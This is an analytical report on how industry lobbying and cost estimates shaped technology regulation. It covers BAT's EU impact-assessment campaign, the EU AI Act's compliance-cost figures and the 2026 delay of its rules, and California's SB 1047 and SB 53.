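An impact assessment compares the likely effects of a proposed law before a government adopts it. The EU had used a weak form for businesses since 1986. In the mid-1990s, British American Tobacco (BAT) began a campaign to make a much stronger version compulsory. The company hoped that officials would find it harder to ban smoking in public or tobacco advertising if they had to prove a risk formally and then weigh the cost of removing it. Smith and colleagues reconstructed the campaign from 714 company documents and 16 interviews.

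A consultancy advised BAT to lobby through a "front" organisation and recruit other large companies. BAT approached the European Policy Centre, a respected Brussels think tank, which set up a Risk Assessment Forum for the company and its allies. Participants included Bayer, Dow, Shell and SmithKline Beecham. They lobbied governments negotiating changes to the EU treaty, and in 1997 the British delegation proposed a protocol that became part of the Treaty of Amsterdam. The protocol called on the Commission to consult widely before proposing laws and to keep burdens on governments, businesses and citizens low and in proportion to the objective. An internal BAT document described the result as an "important victory".

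BAT then helped to organise a conference on risk in April 1998. It agreed to pay, but its involvement remained well hidden. Britain, which held the EU presidency, was the official sponsor. BAT recruited Steve Milloy of The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, the front group created for Philip Morris, as one of the main speakers.

BAT's influence is less certain, because the documents are much better evidence of its aims than of its effects. Its staff had an incentive to claim credit when reporting to their superiors. The main European employers' federation already supported cost–benefit analysis in 1995, and Smith and colleagues accept that the federation might have campaigned without BAT. The passage BAT celebrated does not mention cost–benefit analysis, and the Commission did not introduce its current approach until 2002.

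Tobacco companies have since complained repeatedly that assessments of EU tobacco laws were inadequate. By 2010 these complaints seemed to have delayed the laws without stopping or seriously weakening them. Smith and colleagues think the chemical industry did better with REACH, where the Commission included three industry-sponsored studies in its assessment. Two campaign groups withdrew from the working group monitoring those studies, complaining that the methods were opaque and business risks got too much attention. Peeters, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive*, report that tobacco companies expected the EU's later "Smart Regulation" agenda to increase their influence on health policy, but the EU still adopted the directive.

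BAT's motives do not show that impact assessment is a bad idea. Its supporters argue that it makes decisions more open and rational because governments have to state what they expect a law to do. Harrington and colleagues add that even an overestimate of a rule's cost can be useful if it leads officials to look for a cheaper way to get the same benefit. An assessment can also strengthen the case for a rule, as the EPA's estimate of the benefits of ozone protection did. BAT's own consultants warned that environmental campaigners might "hijack" the new procedures and that a formal assessment might confirm the dangers of second-hand smoke.

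The practical objections are more serious. A company can count the price of new equipment more easily than a health ministry can count the illnesses prevented 20 years from now. The company also holds most of the cost data, economists disagree about how to value a life, and opponents can challenge every step in the procedure. A review of the Commission's 137 assessments from 2005 and 2006 found that more than half did not contain the word "health".

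Harrington and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a best estimate beside the maximum and revise it whenever the rule changes. They also want more studies of what rules cost once in effect. American agencies have had little reason to do them, because few laws require such studies and the results may be embarrassing.

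## The EU AI Act: compliance-cost figures and the delay of the rules

The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, and within three months a think tank predicted that it would cost Europe €31 billion. The Act became law in August 2024, but the EU has since postponed its main duties for high-risk systems. Economists have tried to measure what GDPR cost, but nobody can yet do the same for these duties. Readers can still check the €31 billion estimate by adding up the figures in the published study's tables.

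### What the Act requires

Most duties fall on providers, the companies that put an AI system or model on the European market. A system is high-risk if, for example, it selects job applicants, decides who gets into a school, or controls a safety function in a machine. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) lists the main duties for such systems as risk and quality management, data governance, human oversight, cybersecurity, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. General-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Their providers must document them, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Stricter safety and security duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which the Act treats as a systemic risk. Companies that break these duties can be fined €15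 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

### Where the €31 billion came from

In July 2021, Mueller predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. He worked at the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, the Washington think tank that had presented the GDPR investment results as a simple decline. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’* (2021) told readers to check who sat on the boards of such think tanks. In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticised the Commission's analysis but also called the Center "a high-profile US lobbyist".

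Mueller took his figures from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). CEPS, a Brussels think tank, carried out the study with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They assumed that a typical AI system costs €170,000 to develop, and estimated that meeting all the requirements would cost €29,277 a year, or about 17 per cent of the development cost. The higher of their two market forecasts put European spending on AI at about €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17.2 per cent of that is €31.3 billion.

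CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected to this use of the study on two grounds. The 17 per cent applies only to high-risk systems, which the researchers had assumed to be 10 per cent of the total, but Mueller seemed to have applied it to all AI investment. He had also ignored the work that companies already do, such as checking a product's accuracy before selling it. The calculation can be redone under each assumption from the study's tables. The last two rows scale up the study's results for 10 per cent of systems.

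| Share of AI systems covered | Deducts work companies already do | Includes certification | Cost to the EU, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | No | €31.3 billion |
| 100% | Yes | No | €24.2 billion |
| 10% | No | No | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | Yes | No | €2.4 billion |
| 10% | Yes | Yes | €4.4 billion |
| 25% | Yes | Yes | €11.0 billion |
| 35% | Yes | Yes | €15.5 billion |

All these figures use the higher market forecast. Under the lower forecast, the €31.3 billion falls to €13.6 billion and the €2.4 billion to €1.0 billion. The €31.3 billion also includes €2.7 billion for 2021, although the researchers assumed the law would take effect in 2022.

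The cost estimate depends most on the share of AI systems covered. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission had chosen 10 per cent arbitrarily, and that the sectors the Act called high-risk made up as much as 35 per cent of the economy. The Commission replied that the Act covers particular uses within those sectors. In education, for instance, it covers software that assesses students or decides admissions, but not everything else a school might use. Even a 35 per cent share would not support Mueller's total, since 35 per cent of €31.3 billion is €11 billion. With certification included, the study's method would give €31 billion only if about 71 per cent of AI systems were high-risk.

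Mueller had better reason to doubt the 10 per cent. The study itself says that the true proportion is unknown, as the German MEP Axel Voss pointed out in his critique of the official figures (Voss (2022)). Most later surveys found a higher proportion. In appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which covered 113 European start-ups, between 33 and 50 per cent of systems would have been high-risk. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 18 per cent of a sample of systems as high-risk and could not classify another 40 per cent. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study with funding from the Bavarian government, classified 142 of 559 German start-ups (25.4 per cent) as high-risk. It judged each start-up by its riskiest use of AI, and the high-risk start-ups may not account for a quarter of investment. Still, a cost of two or three times the original study's €4.4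 billion is easier to defend than either the €2.4 billion or the €31 billion.

### The costs for a small firm and the Commission's own estimate

In the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller said that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40 per cent of its profits. That was the study's highest figure for a firm with 100 employees and no quality management system (documented procedures for designing and checking its products). For a firm with 50 employees, the study gave €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the firm already had such a system. Most of the cost is a one-off expense. By Mueller's figures, the business makes about €1 million in profit a year, so the continuing cost of €71,400 would take about 7 per cent of its profits in later years.

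The study may also have set some costs too low. It valued staff time at €32 an hour, which most experts at a workshop on the draft thought too low for AI specialists. They also expected testing to cost more than the €10,000 assumed, because there was no agreed way to test AI systems. The researchers left out legal fees and the income a company loses while it waits for certification. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the researchers counted only compliance costs, not wider market effects, which could include higher consumer prices but also greater trust in AI.

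The European Commission chose even lower figures for its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), which put the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4 to 5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, with verification costing another 2 to 5 per cent. The euro range is consistent with a yearly cost. If high-risk systems account for 10 per cent of the €66 billion of AI investment that the study forecast for 2025, these compliance percentages give €265 million to €331 million for that year, compared with the study's own figure of €726 million.

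One reason for the gap is disagreement over how much to deduct from the costs for work companies would do anyway. The Commission argued that any firm in a competitive market has to make its products accurate and robust. Mueller replied that if this were true, Europe would hardly need the law. The Commission answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will. Both had a point. Work that a company would have done anyway is neither a cost nor a benefit of the Act, so a government that deducts it from the costs should also deduct it from the benefits.

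### OpenAI's paper and the fight over foundation models

The Commission had designed the Act mainly for systems with a specific purpose. In 2022 legislators considered an amendment that would have treated a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. OpenAI objected in a paper that it sent to the Commission that September and that Time magazine published in 2023. The company argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways, and that another part of the Act would already require providers to label such content.

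The version of the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not include the amendment. It gave foundation models, the term then used for large general-purpose models, a separate and shorter list of duties. OpenAI got what it wanted, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk, so the result cannot be credited to one paper. The objection was reasonable, since the amendment could have covered a program that writes birthday verses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for AI regulation at the time, and he could have sincerely wanted it while disliking this clause.

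In November 2023, when the negotiations were almost over, France, Germany and Italy opposed the planned rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties, which would have replaced a binding rule with something close to a voluntary promise. Two European start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had lobbied for lighter rules, and one of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister. Chun and colleagues write that President Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source providers such as Mistral, and that large technology companies lobbied both publicly and covertly. DigitalEurope, the technology industry's European trade association, warned in a joint statement that the Act could regulate start-ups "out of existence", according to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated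 out of existence"*.

The start-ups had a reasonable case, because documentation and testing take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Google's, and the delay would most hurt a European company trying to catch up. But a company that builds a product on someone else's model often cannot inspect how that model works or what went into it. If the Act regulated only the finished product, it would place obligations on a company that lacked the information to meet them.

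The December 2023 agreement kept binding duties for general-purpose models, so the three governments lost on the main question, but they gained some relief. Providers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The threshold for the strict duties, 10²⁵ operations, was reportedly a compromise between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, so those duties cover fewer models than they would have at the lower figure. It is hard to say how much of this Mistral and Aleph Alpha caused, because their governments already wanted national AI champions, though the companies did give them arguments and examples. The case for protecting European independence looked weaker after Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024.

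### The case for a pause

Companies had a stronger case for delaying the high-risk duties than for abolishing them. The Act sets general requirements for providers and leaves the detail to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the European standards bodies were working on about 35 standards and did not expect to finish most of them until the end of 2025 or early 2026. A company needs 6 to 12 months to implement a standard. A firm that needed the full year for a standard published in January 2026 would be ready in January 2027, five months after the high-risk duties were due to apply. The article therefore called for a delay of at least 12 months.

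The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for explaining which uses counted as high-risk, according to TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August*. Industry shares some of the blame for the missing standards, because people from industry sit on the committees that draft them. But a small company with no seat on the committees would have had to guess what the law required and risk a fine if it guessed wrong.

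Another complaint was that the Act repeats other laws. In the opinion article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of DigitalEurope, argues that manufacturers of machines and medical devices already follow the world's strictest product-safety rules. She describes a factory whose safety barriers kept stopping production at night because animals set them off. The manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but gave up after looking at what the Act would require. That is a real loss, but a camera that mistakes a worker for an animal could kill someone, so a regulator has good reason to ask for evidence that it works. She also says, less convincingly, that each of the 300 apps that a car company's staff create every week could count as a new generative AI model. The Act distinguishes a model from a system built on it, and most such apps seem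 to be systems.

Europe was behind in AI investment before any of the high-risk duties applied, so the duties cannot have caused the gap, although the prospect of them may have put off some investors. Bonefeld-Dahl puts Europe's share of global AI investment at 7.5 per cent. *Measuring AI investment*, also from the OECD's site, estimates spending on AI research and development at about €90 billion in the United States and €10 billion in Germany. Supporters of the Act expect it to help. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, point to its regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a system under official supervision before selling it. Two of the four researchers work for companies in an online classifieds group, so industry does not have a single view. The paper relies on historical comparisons with aviation and medicines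 and does not measure the effects of the Act itself.

### The pause letters and the Omnibus

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission in a letter to pause the Act for two years. A group of start-up founders and investors had made a similar appeal a few days earlier. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned. In November, however, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws.

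While Parliament and the member states were negotiating over that proposal in March 2026, the old €31 billion estimate reappeared in the headline of Bonefeld-Dahl's article. An editor may have written the headline, because the figure is not in the text, which puts the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. But she does write that compliance could reduce AI investment by 20 per cent and small firms' profits by up to 40 per cent, the same figures Mueller published in 2021. She also cites the Commission's study for a minimum initial cost of €320,000 for a firm with 50 workers, although the study gives €319,000 as the maximum. Alongside these costs, she claims that there is "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight" in the sectors she represents. No measurement had contradicted the cost forecasts by then, but CEPS had explained more than four years earlier why the €31 billion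 was wrong.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

| | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The companies therefore got less than the two years they had asked for, and no pause for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect by adding bans that cover AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

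Europe's leaders had wanted simpler rules well before the companies wrote their letters. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a September 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, aimed to streamline existing laws. By December, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised to simplify regulation to boost growth, and Meyers (2024), in *Implementing the AI Act*, called the AI Act her first big test. Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause in June 2025, shortly before the companies did. The standards would have been late even without the lobbying.

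The letters may still have affected the length of the delay or the votes of undecided governments, but the dates alone cannot show this. Industry had also spent years telling the same leaders that European regulation was too expensive, so the leaders' wish for simpler rules was not entirely independent of lobbying. The clearest sign that the letters had limited power is that the Commission refused their request to delay the rules for general-purpose models. The standards argument was weaker there because those rules relied on a code of practice, which was published in July 2025.

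The Commission's study forecast that compliance and certification would cost companies €1.45 billion a year by 2025, assuming that 10 per cent of systems are high-risk. At that rate, postponing the duties by 12 to 16 months saves or defers between €1.5 billion and €1.9 billion in costs for companies. Job applicants and students will wait just as long for the Act's protection against faulty systems, and none of the official estimates put a monetary value on that delay.

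## California's SB 1047: claims about jail, start-ups and the state economy

In late August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a bill on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its cost can't be measured because it never took effect, but many of the opponents' claims were about what the bill required, and readers can check those against the text. Lawmakers amended the bill several times, so a claim that was accurate in June could be wrong by September.

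### What the bill required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI. The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024).

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The operations threshold is ten times the EU's for systemic risk. The bill also covered some fine-tuned versions of covered models, meaning versions trained further on new data.

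Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. These harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it would also have required a yearly outside audit.

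The state's Attorney General could seek a penalty if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, these limits are $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages.

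Wiener told Lawfare that he had made significant changes along the way, some of them for open-source developers. The last round, in August, affected several of the disputed claims:

| | Draft of early August 2024 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Yearly statement on compliance | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, without the perjury clause |
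| Shutdown duty | "A covered model", plus modified or unmodified copies the developer controls | Only models and copies the developer controls |
| Fine-tuned models covered | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at any cost | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which checked opponents' claims against the bill's text, reports that the AI developer Anthropic asked for the change to penalties and that this change greatly weakened the bill. Brookings slightly overstates the change when it says the Attorney General could no longer sue before harm was imminent. The final text applied that limit to civil penalties, but not to requests for a court order requiring a developer to comply.

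### "Developers must guarantee safety"

The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The objection concerned the "limited duty exemption" in the spring draft, which let a developer avoid most of the duties by giving reasonable assurance, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. The draft stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", so "guarantee" was inaccurate even then.

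The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a business lobby, made a better objection to the same clause. The draft called for the assurance before training began, but a developer has to train a model to test it. This was a real defect, and CalChamber helped to correct it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that the timing was confusing and removed the exemption in June.

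By the end of August, the bill required only reasonable care, a standard that courts have applied to negligence for centuries. But after the session, CalChamber's web page *Artificial Intelligence* still described the bill as an attempt to make developers "guarantee that their models would never result in certain harms", which was false of the version Newsom vetoed.

### "Developers could go to jail"

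The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter in which start-ups claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported the letter along with a campaign website from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The claim about jail was false. The draft required an officer to sign a statement about a model's risks under penalty of perjury, which means knowingly making a false statement. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that honest mistakes and wrong predictions about a model were not perjury.

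In a letter of 2 August, a16z (2024) made the narrower claim that the bill would create criminal liability "in some cases", which was true of the draft. The firm argued that officers would have to swear to the size of risks that nobody could measure precisely, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger. It was fair to predict such defensive statements, which could also have appeared under the final bill because it kept the risk assessment. Criminal charges were much less likely. Brookings notes that California prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury, though some people feared that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the perjury clause, which the legislature then removed.

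### "Start-ups would be covered"

The claim about start-ups was fairest in the spring. The draft that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed set no minimum training cost, and it also covered models that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations. As training became more efficient, a small company might have built such a model cheaply. Wiener later added the $100 million minimum, partly to exclude start-ups.

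In its August letter, a16z argued that even early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, citing several that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill's $100 million threshold counted only the market price of the computing used to train one model, and start-ups also spend the money they raise on staff. Wiener's reply that start-ups were not covered was also too simple. The bill had no exemption for young companies, so a start-up that spent $150 million on computing to train one model would have had to comply.

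The firm was right about one gap in the draft, which set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, although Brookings counted the firm's claim about this as a misreading. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10²⁵ would cost $30 million, which few start-ups would spend on modifying someone else's model. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same work would cost $3 million, and many more companies could have crossed the threshold. The final bill's $10 million minimum closed the gap.

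Two other arguments in the letter were wrong. The firm claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would fall under the law, but the draft defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model with at least the threshold amount of computing. The firm also cited three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations as evidence that the rules would soon spread. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and those three had been trained from scratch. According to the Assembly committee, the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of the computing needed for coverage.

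### "Open models would end"

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. The developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so opponents warned that requiring a "kill switch" would make open release impossible.

On 1 July, Wiener wrote that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. But the amended text applied that limit only to modified or unmodified copies, and still listed "a covered model" without it. The firm a16z pointed this out on 2 August. On 11 August, Wiener insisted that the bill was clear (*Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024), but the legislature then added the missing words. The objection was reasonable while the draft was ambiguous, but it is wrong about the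 final bill.

Liability for misuse was a more lasting concern. Brookings reports that a determined person could remove the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a company that published a dangerous model had not taken reasonable care. The company might then keep its best models closed, and start-ups that built on them would lose access even though the law did not apply to them. Wiener's point that the bill exempted start-ups did not address this problem. Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose, raised it in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published.

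This prediction was fair only for a few very expensive models, and only if they turned out to be dangerous. It does not support the claim that the bill would end open-source AI, because the bill did not cover cheaper models.

Supporters replied that people could already sue a negligent developer. The firm a16z objected that software contracts usually limit such lawsuits, but the court decision it quoted concerns "pure economic loss", and many of the harms the bill covered were deaths and physical damage. The supporters' argument also limits what they could claim for the bill. If existing negligence law already required as much care, the bill's main new protections were the testing, the audits and the Attorney General's power to act.

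### "Companies would leave California"

Wiener's main answer was that companies could not escape the bill by moving, because it would apply to any developer that did business in California, as the state's privacy law did. But the privacy law explicitly covers companies that do business in the state, and SB 1047's definition of a developer had no such wording. The firm a16z argued that courts would presume the law stopped at the state border, so developers could avoid it by leaving. In the same letter, it argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states. The less the law applied outside California, the weaker that second argument became, though lawyers often make alternative arguments in case one fails. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to decide these questions.

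The firm's economic evidence was also mixed. Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas, and San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. Yet Bay Area start-ups received 52.6 per cent of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2023, according to figures CalChamber itself promoted. The letter also cited an article about Apple withholding AI features from Europe. The article attributed this to the EU's "big tech law", which deals with competition, and withholding a product from customers is different from moving engineers.

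Wiener replied that such predictions "have consistently proven false" and cited the privacy law as his example. He offered no measurements, and the technology industry's continued growth after that law was not enough to prove his point. Neither side had good evidence about how many companies would leave.

### The Encina study

On 12 August 2024, the consulting firm Encina Advisors published a short set of slides, *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*. The firm concluded that SB 1047 would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI industry to close or leave the state. CalChamber publicised the finding in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

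The study does not name a client, but the California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a research group affiliated with CalChamber, lists it among its own reports. Encina had done similar work for the foundation the year before, according to CalChamber's *Economic Analyses Assess Job Loss, Budget Impact of Job Killer Bills*. The foundation therefore probably commissioned this study too. When CalChamber promoted the SB 1047 study, it called the work "a recent analysis" and did not mention the foundation.

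Encina's study does not estimate what the bill would cost. Encina wrote that the loss was difficult to quantify because the industry was so new, and instead described what California could lose, including $1.86 billion in state income tax from one sector. The sector covers research in engineering, the physical sciences and much of the life sciences, so many of its 111,259 workers had nothing to do with AI. Encina also wrote that the state's capital gains tax revenue had risen 32 per cent over ten years, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion. The increase is about 132 per cent, and CalChamber repeated Encina's mistake.

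Encina based its claim that start-ups might be covered on a June interview published by a16z, which was campaigning against the bill. Encina quoted the firm's question about whether researchers' salaries and data counted towards the $100 million. By 5 June, the bill's text already specified that only the cost of computing counted.

No step in Encina's study could have led to a finding of no harm. It described a large industry and some legal uncertainties, and concluded that companies would close or move. It did not count the developers the bill would cover, estimate the price of an audit or examine what companies had done after earlier Californian laws. A rough estimate was possible. For example, if ten developers each spent $5 million a year on testing and audits, the total would be $50 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the $27.4 billion that investors put into Bay Area AI start-ups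 in 2023. The number of developers and the spending per developer are invented, and companies leaving would add to the cost, but a reader could substitute better figures.

Encina Advisors gave figures for other bills. It predicted that a sick-leave bill could eliminate up to 180,000 jobs, and its *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025) estimated that a bill on the use of automated systems in employment could cost businesses at least $523.7 million a year. The SB 1047 study made a stronger prediction, that companies would close or leave, but with less analysis and no figure that later events could contradict.

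### Critics with their own reasons

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, wrote in Fortune on 6 August that the bill was well-meaning but would harm innovation across the country. She thought the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI and that young programmers would suffer if they had to predict every possible use of a model. The draft partly supported her objection about open-source AI, but her concern about young programmers did not match the bill, which did not cover small developers. Li was a respected scientist, but she had a conflict of interest because a16z had invested in her start-up, World Labs.

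Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research team and ran a fund that invests in AI start-ups, objected to regulating the technology at all. He argued that an electric motor can drive a blender or guide a bomb, so the law should regulate what people do with a technology. This is a serious argument about who should bear the legal duty, but it is weaker when only the maker can test a product for dangerous abilities before thousands of people have it.

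Academics at seven University of California campuses and researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement, quoted by CalChamber (2024), that dismissed the bill's benefits as "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". Most academics would never train a covered model, but many depend on open models. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* similarly argued that the bill would reduce access to the most advanced research. An open-source developer could hold these views without investor funding.

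However, the number of letters overstates the number of independent judgements. In August, the venture capital industry's trade association warned that the bill could "stifle innovation, harm California's economy, and undermine America's global leadership in AI" (NVCA, 2024), exactly the words the R Street coalition had already used. Groups that agree often share drafts, so the shared wording doesn't prove deception, but the second letter adds little evidence to the first.

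### The demand for evidence

Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation, discrimination and fake intimate images. On 15 August she and seven other Californian Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. They argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, and that methods for testing models were immature.

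They were right that no AI model had caused such a disaster. But the bill applied to models bigger than any on the market, so evidence of harm from them could not yet exist. Legislators could only look for signs that models were getting closer to having dangerous abilities. Wiener cited biosecurity specialists who had tested recent models and found rapid improvement, and pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified chemical and biological weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, most of which dealt with the present-day problems Lofgren had mentioned.

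The members of Congress also complained that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters, said that the bill did not make the guidance compulsory and that a federal standards agency had published some in July. The final text did require developers to consider the guidance. Wiener acknowledged that the July document on misuse was only a draft.

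Many researchers shared the doubt about catastrophic risk, including some with nothing to gain. No internal documents have appeared that show an opponent privately accepting a danger it publicly denied. On this evidence, the doubt was not manufactured, though several opponents had a financial interest in promoting it.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous in a hospital or a power grid. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Researchers can measure how fast capabilities are growing before anyone is hurt, so this standard differs from demanding proof of past harm. He asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice, and they reported in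 2025.

Newsom also noted in the message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Encina had used the same figure, but it came from a public Forbes list, so its use does not show that the study influenced him. Newsom did not write that companies would leave. Shortly before the veto, he had spoken of a possible "chilling effect", particularly on open source, which suggests that this argument mattered more to him than any estimate of lost tax revenue.

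### SB 53 and what happened next

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September, a year after vetoing SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models before release and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and provides for a public computing cluster, another idea from SB 1047.

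The final law dropped the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. It also does not require the outside audits from 2030 that were in a July 2025 draft analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. According to the committee in September, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and stopped cities from making their own rules for frontier models. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales.

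Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it. CalChamber and two other trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Industry was therefore more divided over publishing safety plans than it had been over liability for catastrophes.

There is no sign so far that the AI industry has left California. Even the Pacific Research Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that blames state policy for driving businesses and families out of California, wrote in April that the AI revolution "is centered in the Bay Area". It also reported that private employment outside health care was falling in the state, but that decline covers all other industries, not just AI. Neither observation isolates the effect of SB 53.

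Even a careful study of SB 53 could not fully test the predictions about SB 1047, because SB 53 lacks the provisions behind opponents' main objections, which concerned liability for misuse, compulsory audits and the effect on open models. If companies stay in California, that shows only that they can tolerate a duty to publish and report. SB 1047 might have driven out more companies than leave under SB 53, but any that leave may also have moved for cheaper electricity or lower taxes.

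Relocation may also be a poor measure of harm, because a developer that wants Californian customers gains little by moving its office if the law applies to anyone who sells to them. The more plausible harm was that companies would keep powerful models closed. That is hard to measure, because a researcher would have to find out which models developers had decided not to publish and why, and companies rarely announce such decisions.

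## US preemption and the 2026 elections: the patchwork and China arguments

State legislatures had enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 by July of that year, according to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). CCIA is a trade association that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Much of the industry asked Congress to override these laws together instead of fighting them one at a time. Supporters of preemption argued that a "patchwork" of fifty different sets of rules would make AI too expensive to sell and use, and that the burden would let China take the lead. Congress had passed no such law by December 2026.

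### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The bill set no federal rules to replace state ones, whereas the 1965 cigarette labelling law at least required a federal warning.

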